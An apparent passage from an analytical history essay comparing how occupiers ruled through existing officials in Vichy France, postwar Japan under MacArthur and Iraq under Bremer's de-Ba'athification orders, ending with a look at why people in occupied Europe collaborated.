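Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, object that the Germans placed the line deliberately. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler told his generals to keep certain connections across central France and down the Atlantic coast inside the occupied zone, and General Alfred Jodl drew the line on a map accordingly. The appendix to the armistice names one of these connections, placing the line 20 kilometres east of the railway from Tours to Angoulême and Libourne.

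The Germans wanted these railways for moving troops, and resisters attacked them for the same reason. At least two thirds of the sabotage in the study was against railways. In the four departments, 17 percent of municipalities had a double-track line, the kind used for main routes, but 78 percent of the sabotage took place in those municipalities. Within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line, 40 percent of municipalities on the German side had such a railway, compared with 19 percent on the Vichy side.

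The table separates the two kinds of municipality, using Ferwerda and Miller's counts of sabotage and Kocher and Monteiro's map of the railways. The averages for all municipalities follow from the other columns and the number of municipalities in each group.

| Distance from the line | All municipalities: German side / Vichy side | With a double-track railway | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.51 / 0.46 | 3.41 / 2.33 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
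| Up to 10 km | 1.02 / 0.40 | 2.81 / 2.61 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| Up to 20 km | 0.80 / 0.41 | 2.57 / 2.76 | 0.10 / 0.15 |

The German side had two to three times as much sabotage overall. Among municipalities with a main railway, most of the difference disappears, and within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line it reverses. None of the remaining differences is statistically significant. However, the comparison closest to the line is weak evidence either way, because it includes only 31 municipalities with a double-track railway. Even if French rule had reduced sabotage there by a third, the test would probably have missed it.

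Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015, in a paper that Kocher and Monteiro answer point by point. They argued that local commanders and negotiators had settled the line's exact course for many small reasons. In Charente and Vienne the main railway lay some 20 kilometres away, so it could not explain differences between villages much closer to the line. They also found that railway sabotage was still higher on the German side after they adjusted for the total length of track in each municipality, counting double track twice.

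The critics' answers are mostly convincing. Small changes to the line did not move any strategic railway to the other side. More than three quarters of the sabotage happened in Cher and Saône-et-Loire, where main railways ran close to the line. Counting double track twice also gives a main route to the Atlantic only as much weight as two branch lines between villages. When Ferwerda and Miller measured sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway, they too found no significant difference between the zones.

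The study also provides little evidence about 1940–42, when Vichy was most useful to Germany, because there was very little sabotage on either side of the demarcation line in those years. Only 32 of the 686 dated acts of sabotage in the critics' data happened before the Germans abolished the line as a barrier in early 1943. More than half came after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, when resisters were helping to cut off German reinforcements. By then German troops had been in both zones for more than a year, and a group based on one side could easily attack a railway on the other. The study therefore measures, at best, a lasting effect of two years of separate rule.

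The co-optation argument may hold up better than the estimate. In *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher describe a database of violent events that they built from about 160,000 file cards compiled by French historians after the war. Their preliminary result for the whole country is that German repression and French resistance both depended on how many political extremists, on the left and right, lived in a place. They connect this with what historians call a "Franco-French war", in which the right used German protection to attack the left and the left took up arms.

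That fits Ferwerda and Miller's claim that people the regime excluded were more likely to fight it, but it doesn't prove that exclusion was the cause. The republic had already banned the Communist Party in September 1939, so communists had worked underground before Vichy existed. After June 1941, they also had a reason to fight Germany that had nothing to do with who governed France.

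## Japan after 1945: the emperor and the civil service

The United States occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952 and ruled it through the government it had just defeated. While Germany had mainly wanted the governments of western Europe to keep order and deliver goods, the Americans wanted Japanese officials to carry out reforms, some of which would weaken the officials themselves and their allies. The case therefore shows how far an occupier can use a country's own officials to change that country.

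### The September instructions

On 10 August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, Japan offered to accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his powers as sovereign. The United States replied that the emperor and his government would be subject to a supreme commander, and promised nothing about the throne. Emperor Hirohito accepted, announced his decision to the country by radio on 15 August and ordered his forces to cease fire.

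Finn, who served in the occupation as a naval officer and later as a diplomat, describes in *Winners in Peace* (1992) how close Japan then came to direct rule. The supreme commander, General Douglas MacArthur, had signed proclamations that put all powers of government under his authority, set up military courts and made occupation money legal tender. On 3 September the foreign minister, Shigemitsu Mamoru, rushed to see him and promised that the Japanese government would issue whatever orders he needed. MacArthur suspended the proclamations. Shigemitsu leaked the conversation to the press, and MacArthur asked Washington to confirm that he did not have to discuss the extent of his powers with the Japanese.

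On 6 September, President Truman approved the U.S. State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)* (1945), which made the emperor and the government subordinate to MacArthur. He was to control Japan through them "to the extent that such an arrangement produces satisfactory results", and could act directly, with force if necessary, when it did not. Because the surrender was unconditional, the United States would keep the promises in its terms as a matter of policy rather than as an obligation to Japan, whereas the Vichy government could cite its armistice with Germany.

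The same day, Truman approved a longer policy, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *U.S. Initial Post-Surrender Policy for Japan* (1945). It called for ruling through Japanese officials because of the character of Japanese society and because the United States wanted to commit as few forces and resources as possible. The policy was "to use the existing form of Government in Japan, not to support it". MacArthur could demand that officials be replaced. If Japanese people used force to make their government less authoritarian, he was to intervene only to protect his troops and the occupation's other aims. According to Finn, this instruction shocked MacArthur, who thought it came close to inviting violence.

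Japanese officials kept their posts but knew they had no guarantee. According to a commentary by the National Diet Library, the Foreign Ministry read the policy on 30 September and concluded that the Americans had not promised to preserve the throne and hoped Japan would reform "voluntarily", before outside pressure forced it to. The uncertainty gave officials a reason to act before they were forced to, as Erik Scavenius had done in Denmark.

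### From headquarters to the village

MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo had about 5,000 people at its peak, or one for every 14,000 Japanese. It issued some 6,000 numbered instructions in under seven years. Each went first to a liaison office that the Japanese had set up in August 1945 and staffed partly with diplomats who no longer had diplomatic work. The liaison office passed it to the ministry concerned.

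The ministry could put a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, or issue an ordinance. An imperial decree of 20 September 1945 gave such ordinances the force of law and set heavy penalties for disobeying them. Prefectures, towns and villages then carried out the measures. American teams of about 50 people, in 53 places, watched and reported on the results. By 1948 the sections of headquarters were dealing directly with their counterparts in the ministries, and the liaison office closed.

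Land reform shows how a supervisory administration like this one could change a country. About 65 percent of Japanese farmers rented some or all of their land, and tenants typically gave the owner half the crop. The early American policy papers did not mention land reform. In late 1945 the Japanese cabinet proposed its own law, which let tenants buy land but allowed each landlord to keep 12.25 acres. Half of all tenants rented less than 1.2 acres, so a landlord could have kept about ten such tenants.

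Experts at headquarters thought the government's first land reform plan far too generous to landlords, and on 9 December 1945 they ordered it to prepare a more thorough one. Under the law the Diet passed in October 1946, landlords who lived elsewhere had to sell all their rented land. Those who lived in the village could keep about 2.5 acres of it in most of Japan. The state bought the rest at fixed prices, which inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. Elected commissions in more than 10,000 towns and villages decided which fields had to be sold. Each commission had five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land. By 1950 tenants farmed about 10 percent of the land, down from 46 percent.

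The Americans set the limit on how much land a landlord could keep, but they had to rely on village records and neighbours to learn who farmed which field. Tenants stood to gain from the law, so they watched the landlords more closely than any American team could have.

### Orders that officials changed or avoided

Some of the costliest evasion happened before the Americans arrived. In the two weeks after the emperor's broadcast, officers paid out all the money left in the military budget, including pensions years in advance. Other officials handed stockpiles worth several billion dollars to dealers, who hoarded them or sold them on the black market.

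Open resistance to headquarters usually failed. On 4 October MacArthur ordered the government to free political prisoners, abolish the secret police and dismiss the home minister, and the cabinet resigned the next day. Yoshida Shigeru, the new foreign minister, reportedly tried to limit the order to non-communists, so that the old security law would still cover communists, but this also failed.

Headquarters also wanted a more liberal constitution. The cabinet's committee proposed only small changes, so MacArthur had his own staff write a draft in about a week in February 1946, and the government had to base its own draft on it. Japanese officials had more success in changing the details and the translation. The American draft gave foreigners equal protection under the law. The officials got that article removed in negotiations and used a word for "the people" that can be read as "Japanese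 nationals", which left the several hundred thousand Koreans and Taiwanese who remained in Japan less protected. Few Americans could check a Japanese text closely, and only two of MacArthur's section chiefs had lived in Japan for long before the war.

Enforcement was also uneven. The Evening Post's *MacArthur's Decision* (1945) reported in December that men from the abolished military police were slipping into the civil police with help from friends there, and that farmers had delivered only 11 percent of the rice the government had assessed. The shortfall was probably due more to farmers, who could sell for far more on the black market, than to officials.

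### MacArthur's troop estimates

In his *Statement Issued by the Supreme Commander, Allied Forces in Japan* of 17 September 1945, MacArthur said a military government might have needed "several million troops" because it would have had to replace hundreds of thousands of officials. By using the existing Japanese government, he said, he would probably need no more than 200,000 men within six months.

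Japan had about 72 million people at the end of the war. The table shows his estimates and the actual numbers from Finn as ratios.

| Figure | Troops | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the administration, taking "several million" as three | 3,000,000 | 42 |
| Indicting the emperor (MacArthur's estimate of January 1946) | at least 1,000,000 | at least 14 |
| American ground troops in Japan, autumn 1945 | about 460,000 | 6.4 |
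| MacArthur's forecast for spring 1946 | 200,000 | 2.8 |
| Occupation troops at the end of 1948, with a population near 80 million | 117,580 | 1.5 |

The rule of thumb for a country in revolt gives 1.44 million for Japan, less than half the top figure. The 200,000 also leaves out the Japanese police, who numbered just under 100,000. Including them, as Quinlivan included police in his cases, raises the ratio to about 4 per 1,000 people.

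The statement angered Washington. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, cabled MacArthur that the White House and the State Department feared its effects (*The Chief of Staff (Marshall) to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur*, 1945). They were trying to persuade Congress to keep conscription, which was harder if the occupation needed so few men, and they worried about America's standing in the Far East. Dean Acheson of the State Department said publicly that occupation forces carried out policy and did not set it.

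These objections were about politics, not whether 200,000 was correct. But Marshall also noted that he had asked for a formal estimate on 30 August and 14 September and had no answer. MacArthur replied in *General of the Army Douglas MacArthur to the Chief of Staff (Marshall)* (1945), calling the figure his "personal estimate" and saying that reporters had been pressing him. The formal answer depended on calculations still to come from Manila. Time magazine reported that MacArthur had previously estimated 500,000 and then 400,000.

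The low figure was about right. One of the two American armies in Japan disbanded at the end of 1945, leaving roughly 200,000 men. Nobody could test the high figure, but there are reasons to doubt it. MacArthur had criticism to answer, because three days before his statement the *New York Times* had complained that the occupation was treating the emperor as a junior partner. In the same statement he said that his first troops had landed outnumbered "a thousand to one". Finn gives 4,200 Americans near the landing site, against 300,000 Japanese soldiers around Tokyo and 3 million in the home islands, which is about 70 to one around Tokyo and 700 to one across the home islands.

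MacArthur also compared his policy with replacing the clerks as well as the ministers, which hardly anyone would have chosen to do. The Americans had no national government to work through in their zone of Germany, so they ran the upper levels themselves and used German mayors, clerks and police below. A year or so later, a constabulary of about 2 per 1,000 inhabitants kept order there, with other troops in reserve. A similar arrangement in Japan would have required more men than ruling through the government in Tokyo, but probably not millions.

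The evidence that indirect rule saved manpower is better than the evidence for how much it saved. The policy of 6 September gave economy of force as a reason for it. The historian Richard Frank, in the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, adds that the United States did not have enough administrators with the language and technical skills to govern Japan directly.

### The cable that protected the emperor

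Washington had not yet decided what to do with Hirohito. On 29 November 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that the emperor was "not immune from arrest, trial and punishment as a War Criminal" and ordered him to collect evidence secretly. They assumed that the question of a trial would come up once "the occupation can proceed satisfactorily without him", according to a private transcription titled *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals* (2021). The emperor's fate therefore depended partly on whether the occupation still needed him. MacArthur was best placed to judge that, and he had planned before the surrender to rule with the emperor's help.

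MacArthur answered Eisenhower on 25 January 1946. According to a summary in the National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower, Commander in Chief, U.S. Army Forces, Pacific* (2003), he said he had found no evidence of war crimes by the emperor, and that indicting him would cause such disorder that the occupation would last longer and need more people. Swann (1999), in *Democratization and the Evasion of War Responsibility*, quotes his estimate of "a minimum of a million troops" for an indefinite number of years. MacArthur also warned that he might have to import several hundred thousand civil servants.

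A million troops would have been a reasonable figure for a Japan in revolt, since the usual rule of thumb gives a higher number. But a revolt was doubtful, because by then Japan had no army to rebel. MacArthur himself had announced in October that its armed forces were "completely abolished". Hirohito's authority had mattered enormously in August, when millions of armed men could have ignored the surrender and nearly all of them obeyed it. MacArthur claimed to have researched the emperor's role as fully as he could, but both Swann and Frank conclude that no real investigation took place.

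Swann also found contrary evidence from within the occupation. In December 1945 an intelligence unit in Tokyo reported that the Allies were "unduly apprehensive" about removing the emperor. It expected at most brief demonstrations, mainly in the countryside. In an American survey in early 1946, only 4 percent of Japanese recalled feeling worry, shame or sorrow for the emperor when they heard of the surrender.

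This evidence is also weak, because people who were hungry and had just lost a war may not have thought first of the emperor but might still have objected to seeing him on trial. Later surveys found that most Japanese wanted to keep the throne. A trial could have caused real trouble, and some ministers might have refused to serve. But MacArthur had a policy to defend and didn't show how he arrived at a figure of a million soldiers, so his cable is better evidence of what he wanted than of what a trial would have caused.

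It also addressed only an indictment, though Hirohito could instead have abdicated in favour of his 12-year-old son, which would have kept the throne and its authority. Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, and several of the emperor's own relatives favoured abdication at various times. Headquarters told the palace to stop discussing it.

MacArthur got his way. In April 1946, as Acheson (1946) told American diplomats in Asia, the directive on war crimes trials barred any action against the emperor without a special order from Washington, and Washington never sent one.

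PBS calls the arrangement between MacArthur and the emperor an "implicit bargain". It carried a serious risk for the emperor, who had to do his part without a guarantee that MacArthur would protect him. On 1 January 1946 he publicly denied being a living god, before he had any assurance about a trial. In February, an American general handed over the draft constitution and told the ministers that MacArthur wanted to protect the emperor but was not all-powerful, and that accepting the draft would make the emperor safer. The protection was useful to the Americans partly because its uncertainty gave the ministers a reason to accept the draft.

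MacArthur kept his side of the bargain. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive, Japanese sources said in January 1949 that he had told Hirohito not to expect to abdicate or share responsibility for the war. Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, and six other leaders had been executed weeks earlier. By then, putting Hirohito on trial would have discredited the occupation's settlement, so MacArthur had little reason to break his word.

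### A purge that mostly spared civil servants

In early October 1945 MacArthur wanted to delay a general purge of officeholders because it might disrupt the government, although his order of 4 October removed some 4,800 special police who had watched for unorthodox opinions. The general purge began on 4 January 1946, when he ordered the government to dissolve militarist societies and dismiss everyone who had misled the Japanese people into war, as the Otago Daily Times' *Removal from Office* (1946) reported.

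The purge removed people mainly by category. Anyone who had held certain posts or belonged to certain organisations lost public office and could not return to it, whatever they had personally done. Hans Baerwald, who worked on the purge at occupation headquarters, gave the totals in *The Purge of Japanese Leaders under the Occupation* (1959).

| Group | People purged | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
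| Military | 167,035 | 79.4% |
| Politicians | 34,892 | 16.6% |
| Ultranationalists | 3,438 | 1.6% |
| Business leaders | 1,898 | 0.9% |
| Civil servants | 1,809 | 0.9% |
| Press and other media | 1,216 | 0.6% |
| Total | 210,288 | 100% |

Fewer than one in a hundred of those purged were civil servants. The occupiers needed the ministries, and civil servants also ran much of the screening. Most of the purged soldiers had no army to return to, so barring them from other public posts left no gap in the administration. In Iraq in 2003, the occupiers removed much of the administration as well as soldiers.

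Politicians lost more from the purge than civil servants did, and the civil service gained from their absence. Hatoyama Ichiro's Liberal Party won the most seats in the election of April 1946, but occupation headquarters purged him before he could become prime minister. Yoshida, a career diplomat, took the post instead. He later brought a number of senior civil servants into parliament, two of whom became prime minister. Most people on the purge list had regained their rights by the time the occupation ended in 1952, and Hatoyama became prime minister in 1954.

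The bureaucracy did lose some of its power. At the end of 1947 headquarters had the government abolish the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police and appointed the prefectural governors. Voters now elected the governors.

### What keeping them cost

The historian John Dower argues in *Embracing Defeat* (1999) that sparing the emperor made it much harder for the Japanese to face their part in the war. Soldiers had fought in his name and under his formal command, so if he bore no responsibility, ordinary people had less reason to think about their own. Swann argues that the same decision partly explains the government's long refusal to settle with prisoners of war, forced labourers and women enslaved for the army.

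Protecting the emperor also compromised the war crimes trial in Tokyo. The chief prosecutor told his staff that anyone who could not accept the decision not to prosecute the emperor should go home. In March 1946, one of MacArthur's aides reportedly told a Japanese admiral that it would be convenient if Tojo took all the blame. Tojo testified at the end of 1947 that no Japanese subject would act against the emperor's will, which implied that the emperor had wanted the war. The prosecution's contacts urged him to correct himself, and he did so a week later.

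Once the emperor's position depended on the Americans, he sometimes did more for them than they asked. In May 1946 about 250,000 people gathered in front of the palace to demand food. A few days later he appealed to the nation to put aside selfish desires and act as a family. In September 1947, four months after the new constitution took away his political powers, he let MacArthur's political adviser know that he hoped American troops would stay in Okinawa for a long time. The people of Okinawa, who were already living under direct American military rule, had no say in the message.

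Dower makes a related criticism of the bureaucracy. MacArthur governed by decree through ministries that answered to him, not to voters, so officials had nearly seven years of practice in governing without much public argument. The economic ministries became especially strong because headquarters relied on them to allocate scarce materials and foreign currency. Ruling through existing officials also preserved their prejudices. The election law of December 1945 gave women the vote but suspended it for Koreans and Taiwanese living in Japan, and in 1952 the government stripped them of Japanese nationality.

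One argument for keeping the emperor is that famine seemed likely in 1946. Frank thinks keeping him was plainly prudent then, because he could help calm a hungry country, although American food shipments did more. Frank would later have made him abdicate and accept responsibility for the war. The land reform and the constitution are evidence against the charge that using old officials meant keeping the old order. Both outlasted the occupation, probably in part because Japanese officials turned them into working law.

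But the occupiers could have achieved those results without giving the emperor complete immunity. Abdication would have left the ministries intact, and the land reform depended on the Agriculture Ministry and the tenants, not on Hirohito. The case for keeping the civil service is therefore much stronger than the case for shielding the emperor from all responsibility.

### Other reasons the Japanese complied

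Even without the emperor, Japan in 1945 was an unlikely place for an insurgency. Bombing had destroyed about half of its 66 larger cities, taken together, and left 8.5 million people homeless. City dwellers lived on roughly 1,000 calories a day and spent much of their time looking for food. Japan was an island country with no neighbour ready to arm rebels, and no exiled government was calling on people to resist, as the Norwegian king had done from London.

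Many Japanese also blamed their own leaders for the disaster. Wartime propaganda had led them to expect murder and rape from the Americans. American soldiers did commit crimes, some serious, but nothing on that scale. ADST's *Douglas MacArthur, America's Emperor of Japan* (2015), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, quotes an American who remembered people as grateful because they had feared much worse. Someone on the occupying staff was likely to hear more gratitude than resentment, and censorship kept most criticism of the occupation out of the newspapers.

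The reforms gave several large groups something to lose if the occupation failed. Tenants got land, women got the vote, and union membership rose from a few thousand to nearly 5 million by the end of 1946. The Allies had also said they would leave once Japan was disarmed and had a peaceful government chosen by its people.

People protested mostly against Japanese ministers and employers, who set rations and wages. MacArthur stepped in directly when the protests threatened to go further. In May 1946 he warned against mass demonstrations, and he later banned a general strike planned for 1 February 1947, which the unions then called off. Because he normally stayed in the background, the cabinet took most of the blame for hunger and inflation. In April 1947 voters turned Yoshida's government out of office, while the occupation continued.

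## Iraq in 2003: an occupier removes the administration

The United States first planned to govern Iraq through its existing officials, as it had governed Japan. Ward (2005), in *The Coalition Provisional Authority's Experience with Governance in Iraq*, describes a plan to remove Saddam Hussein, organise a new regime quickly and keep the bureaucracy in place to run the country.

The military plans also relied on Iraqi soldiers to help keep order, and American forces had dropped leaflets promising no reprisals against those who laid down their arms. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of March 2003, expected to have fewer than 30,000 American troops in Iraq by August. That would have been fewer than 1.2 soldiers per 1,000 people in a country of about 25 million, roughly half the ratio of the US Constabulary in occupied Germany.

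L. Paul Bremer, a retired American diplomat, reached Baghdad on 12 May to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation's government. Within eleven days he had signed one order that removed many senior officials and another that abolished the army.

### The two orders

The Coalition Provisional Authority's Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), dismissed anyone in the top four ranks of the Ba'ath Party, which had ruled Iraq since 1968, from public jobs and barred them from future ones. It also dismissed managers in the top three layers of ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals if they were full party members, even at a lower rank. A village teacher could therefore lose his job for holding a senior party rank, and a hospital director could lose his even as an ordinary full member. Both rules applied regardless of what the person had done, although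 the order also provided for criminal investigations.

Bremer called the order narrow because American intelligence expected it to affect about 20,000 people, or 1 percent of party members. That percentage assumes a party of two million. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, British defence intelligence had estimated 600,000 to 700,000 members, which would make 20,000 about 3 percent.

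John Sawers, the British representative in Baghdad, thought the party's top three ranks contained up to 5,000 people and the top four about 30,000, so most of the people at risk were in the fourth. He first preferred to stop at three ranks, but Iraqi politicians persuaded him to include the fourth. They argued that party officials at that level began to receive free housing and other privileges. The Inquiry concluded that stopping at three could have done far less damage.

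Order 2, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), used a much simpler test and dismissed everyone who worked for a listed body. The list included the armed forces, the defence and information ministries, the intelligence services and the National Olympic Committee. Bremer spared the interior ministry because it ran the police, customs "and, incredibly, the sewer system", as he wrote to the Pentagon on 19 May.

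| | Order 1, 16 May 2003 | Order 2, 23 May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | High party rank, or full membership and a senior post | Employment by a listed body |
| People affected | 20,000–33,000 expected; about 35,000 removed by late 2004 | About 400,000 at the defence ministry alone |
| Pay | Salary stopped; Bremer announced pensions for thousands in April 2004 | One month's pay, but nothing for senior party members |
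| Appeal | Exemptions for individuals; review committees from June 2003 | Colonels and above had to prove they were not senior party members |

In the same letter Bremer warned of "increased terrorism" and more crime if he cut off all military pensioners. He therefore kept paying most existing pensions. But an officer who had not retired by 16 April got a month's pay and no pension, however long he had served.

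Dismissed soldiers could apply individually for civilian jobs or for a new army. Bremer planned to train about 40,000 men for the new army over two and a half years, a tenth of the number he had dismissed from the defence ministry. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, first heard of the order the day before Bremer signed it.

### Who decided on exemptions

In June 2003 Bremer set up committees to hear appeals against Order 1. They could consider whether someone had joined the party to keep a job, and whether the occupation needed that person. But exemptions came slowly, and Bremer's colleague Ryan Crocker suggested that Iraqis would judge individual cases better.

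Bremer had appointed a Governing Council of Iraqi politicians. In September it put Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile, in charge of de-Ba'athification. Chalabi's commission cancelled the exemptions given to members of the fourth rank and extended the ban to other parts of public life, including the media. In November Bremer gave these decisions legal force and transferred the whole process to the council. In a memorandum of 8 December, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification* (2003), he explained the transfer to his staff and ordered them to stop taking part in the process.

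Under the rules of January 2004, people in the top three ranks could not appeal, but those in the fourth rank could, as could less senior party members who had lost management posts. In April Bremer told Iraqis that the policy was right but "poorly implemented", and promised that thousands of teachers would return to work. He later said it had been a mistake to hand the process to politicians, and the Iraq Inquiry agreed. The old regime's opponents ran the screening in Iraq and had strong reasons to widen it, whereas the Japanese purge had left much of the screening to civil servants.

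By December 2004, according to an adviser to the Iraqi prime minister, about 15,000 of the 35,000 people removed had been allowed back, and another 8,000 were waiting for a decision. His total of 35,000 can't include the army.

### Soldiers, ministries and schools

Within days of Order 2, former soldiers gathered outside Bremer's headquarters and American bases to demand the salaries and pensions the order had taken from them. In Mosul, Iraqi policemen shot one demonstrator dead and wounded three, which set off a riot. Eighteen American soldiers were wounded there over the next two days. Bremer soon announced that he would pay former soldiers after all.

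The loss of senior officials is also well documented. On 29 May Bremer told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he needed more qualified staff because of de-Ba'athification. He never got enough, and his organisation operated with about a third fewer people than it needed. Only seven people served for its full fourteen months. In early 2004 it had 1,196 staff, or one for every 21,000 Iraqis. MacArthur's headquarters in Japan had one for every 14,000 people and could leave most of the work to intact ministries.

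The damage to the ministries is harder to judge. Many officials stayed, so Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded the coalition's troops, exaggerated when he said the order eliminated "the entire government and civic capacity of the nation". Bremer replied to critics in June 2003 that in practice the order affected only directors general. He said he had exempted nearly all of those in charge of administration because nobody else could pay public salaries.

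Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, counted 10,000 departures in the first three months and noted that more senior jobs change hands after a US presidential election. But Bremer had few replacements, whereas a new president brings them in and keeps the career staff.

Schools lost many staff because party membership had been a normal route into teaching. By May 2004 about 12,000 employees in primary and secondary education had lost their jobs, and 4,600 had appealed successfully. Some of those 4,600 then had to compete for posts with about 6,000 teachers whom Saddam had dismissed for political reasons. In several southern provinces, local groups blocked the appeals altogether. In Kirkuk, the American commander Raymond Odierno gave teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority.

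Estimates of the schools' share vary widely. *De-Baathification Statistics* (2005) quotes an Iraqi official, al-Lami, who said that up to 100,000 people were affected and that over 80 percent of them worked in education. The British figures suggest about a third of a much smaller total. Al-Lami may have counted people who came under the rules but never lost their jobs.

### Former officers in the insurgency

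Bremer and David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, agreed in May 2003 that the two orders would create "a new reservoir of angry men". An insurgency grew that summer, mainly among Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's regime.

In February 2005 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that former Ba'athists formed the hard core of the Sunni insurgents and were the most effective among them. Most of the others were disaffected Iraqis who probably had no long-term political aims. In July the committee reported that insurgents widely used the old regime's military expertise, although the Ba'ath Party itself had little influence over them.

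There is therefore good evidence that people from the old regime fought and that their skills mattered. The claim that they fought because Bremer had dismissed them is an inference. David Petraeus, who commanded the American division in Mosul, believed that Order 2 had created tens of thousands of additional enemies, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Odierno said that decisions in Baghdad that alienated local people got his soldiers killed. Both men saw the effects at close range, but Petraeus's figure is an impression rather than a count. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Order 1 had also contributed to the insurgency by adding to the unemployed and disaffected.

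Former officers had other reasons to fight. They had lost a war and their position in society, and foreign troops occupied their country. British defence intelligence thought that some would accept nothing less than the party's return to power, and a pension would hardly have satisfied them. It added that most former Ba'athists might not want the party back in power. The orders probably made the most difference to those who didn't, because they might have served a new government if it had employed them.

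The political effects lasted much longer than the occupation, which formally ended in June 2004. The International Center for Transitional Justice (2013), which had access to the de-Ba'athification commission's staff and files, found that the process polarised Iraqi politics and contributed to severe instability up to the elections of 2010. Iraqi politicians had controlled the process for more than six years by then, so Bremer's original order can't explain all of these effects.

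### The case for the orders

Walter Slocombe, the adviser who drafted Order 2, said the order only recognised what had already happened, because Iraq's soldiers had gone home during the invasion. Bremer's letter of 19 May partly supports him. In it, Bremer explained that payments would take time because his staff had no lists of the army's employees and no contact with its administrators.

But American commanders around the country had already reached Iraqi officers and begun to re-form units. The demonstrations also showed that many soldiers were easy to find once they had a reason to come forward. Bremer could not have put the army back on the streets immediately because it had dispersed, but he could have kept paying soldiers while he decided what to do with them.

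The ministries had also broken down before he arrived. Looters had wrecked government buildings, and staff had fled. By mid-April, Iraq was generating 711 megawatts of electricity, down from 4,075 before the invasion. Order 1 came a month later, so it did not cause the initial collapse, but it did remove people who might have helped with the repairs.

A better argument for the orders is that many Iraqis would not have accepted the old officials. Shia and Kurdish leaders, whose communities Saddam had persecuted, welcomed Order 1 and objected to rebuilding his army. Before Bremer arrived, the Americans had appointed senior party figures as their main partners at the health and trade ministries, and Sawers reported that people in Baghdad feared the Ba'athists would return. In Robinson's terms, such officials could make a bargain with the occupier but not with much of the population.

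Polls in August 2003 found that more than 94 percent of Iraqis wanted all or some Ba'athists removed from office. That figure includes people who wanted only some removed, so it doesn't show that Iraqis wanted an order as wide as Bremer's. The politicians he consulted were mostly Shia and Kurdish, and their parties stood to gain from the vacant posts. Ali Allawi, later a minister, thought even many Shia found it hard to accept the complete dissolution of the army, which had more public respect than the police.

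### What the comparison with Japan can show

According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, American officials hoped to repeat the success of the occupations of Germany and Japan. The occupiers of Japan had also dissolved its army, but no insurgency followed, so that step alone is not enough to cause one.

The occupations differed more in how they treated civilian officials. Even excluding the 12,000 school employees, de-Ba'athification removed more than 30 times as many public employees per head of population as the Japanese purge.

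But Japan's emperor and government had surrendered, so Japanese officials who worked for the occupation were also obeying their own superiors. Saddam went into hiding in April 2003, and nobody with recognised authority surrendered for Iraq or told its officials to cooperate. Even if Bremer had kept them all, each would have had to decide whether serving him was safe and right.

Other differences made Iraq harder than Japan to govern through its old administration. Looters had emptied the ministries, Iraqis were deeply divided over the old regime, and former Ba'athist leaders could organise from Syria. MacArthur faced none of these difficulties, so the success of indirect rule in Japan is weak evidence that it would have worked in Iraq.

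The Japanese case shows that an occupier can abolish an army without also dismissing large numbers of civilian officials. Bremer had a less drastic option for civilian officials in Iraq. Jack Straw, then Britain's foreign secretary, recalled that Franks had wanted to remove only the obviously bad officials and vet the rest later. Teachers and engineers could have kept working while investigators checked their records. But nearly all the Iraqi leaders Bremer consulted wanted all four ranks removed at once, so he would have had to ask them to wait.

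## Why people collaborate and why they stop

Many Iraqi teachers had joined the Ba'ath Party to get a job, and Bremer's order dismissed them along with the party's believers. People in occupied Europe also served the Germans for different reasons. A Dutchman who had joined the police in 1935 and one who volunteered for the Germans in 1941 might both end up arresting people for the SS, but the volunteer had chosen to serve the Germans, while the policeman would have had to give up his job to stop.

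### Officials who stayed

Most officials served the occupier by continuing to go to work. The wish to keep one's post is hard to observe until someone attaches a condition to the post. Vichy did this to French judges in 1941, when it required them to swear personal loyalty to Pétain. Only one, Paul Didier of the Paris court, is known to have refused. The government suspended him and sent him to an internment camp.

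We can infer little from the oath about what the other judges thought of Pétain, since swearing it took only a few words and Didier lost his job and his freedom for refusing. The same is true of the Dutch officials who signed the declaration of descent. Many officials also believed the lesser-evil argument, or said they did. That argument and the salary were both reasons to stay in office, so we can rarely tell which one motivated a particular official.

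Fear of prison or death puts more pressure on officials than fear of losing a salary, but it explains less of their collaboration than they later claimed. The Antwerp police rounded up Jews under threat of prison in August 1942, but joined another raid two weeks later without being threatened.

Fear could also discourage collaboration. In the last years of the war the Danish resistance killed about 400 people, most of them suspected informers, so anyone who informed for the Germans in 1944 risked being killed long before a court could try him.

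### Volunteers who joined

Pay was a clear motive for some volunteers. In 1943 a German office in Amsterdam began paying a bounty, at first 7.50 guilders, for each Jew found in hiding. The journalist Ad van Liempt reconstructed in *Kopgeld* (2002) how one group of about 50 Dutchmen, the Henneicke Column, caught between 8,000 and 9,000 people in about half a year. Most of the men belonged to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, so they were hardly indifferent to politics. But before the bounty they had worked for an office that listed the furniture in Jewish homes, and the money led them to start hunting people.

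Ideology mattered more among those who enlisted to fight. About 12,000 Danes applied to join the Waffen-SS, the SS's own army, and about 6,000 served in it. The Danish historians Claus Bundgård Christensen, Niels Bo Poulsen and Peter Scharff Smith studied them in *Under hagekors og Dannebrog* (1998). Many had belonged to the tiny Danish Nazi party or came from the German-speaking minority near the border, so the volunteers were far from representative of the country.

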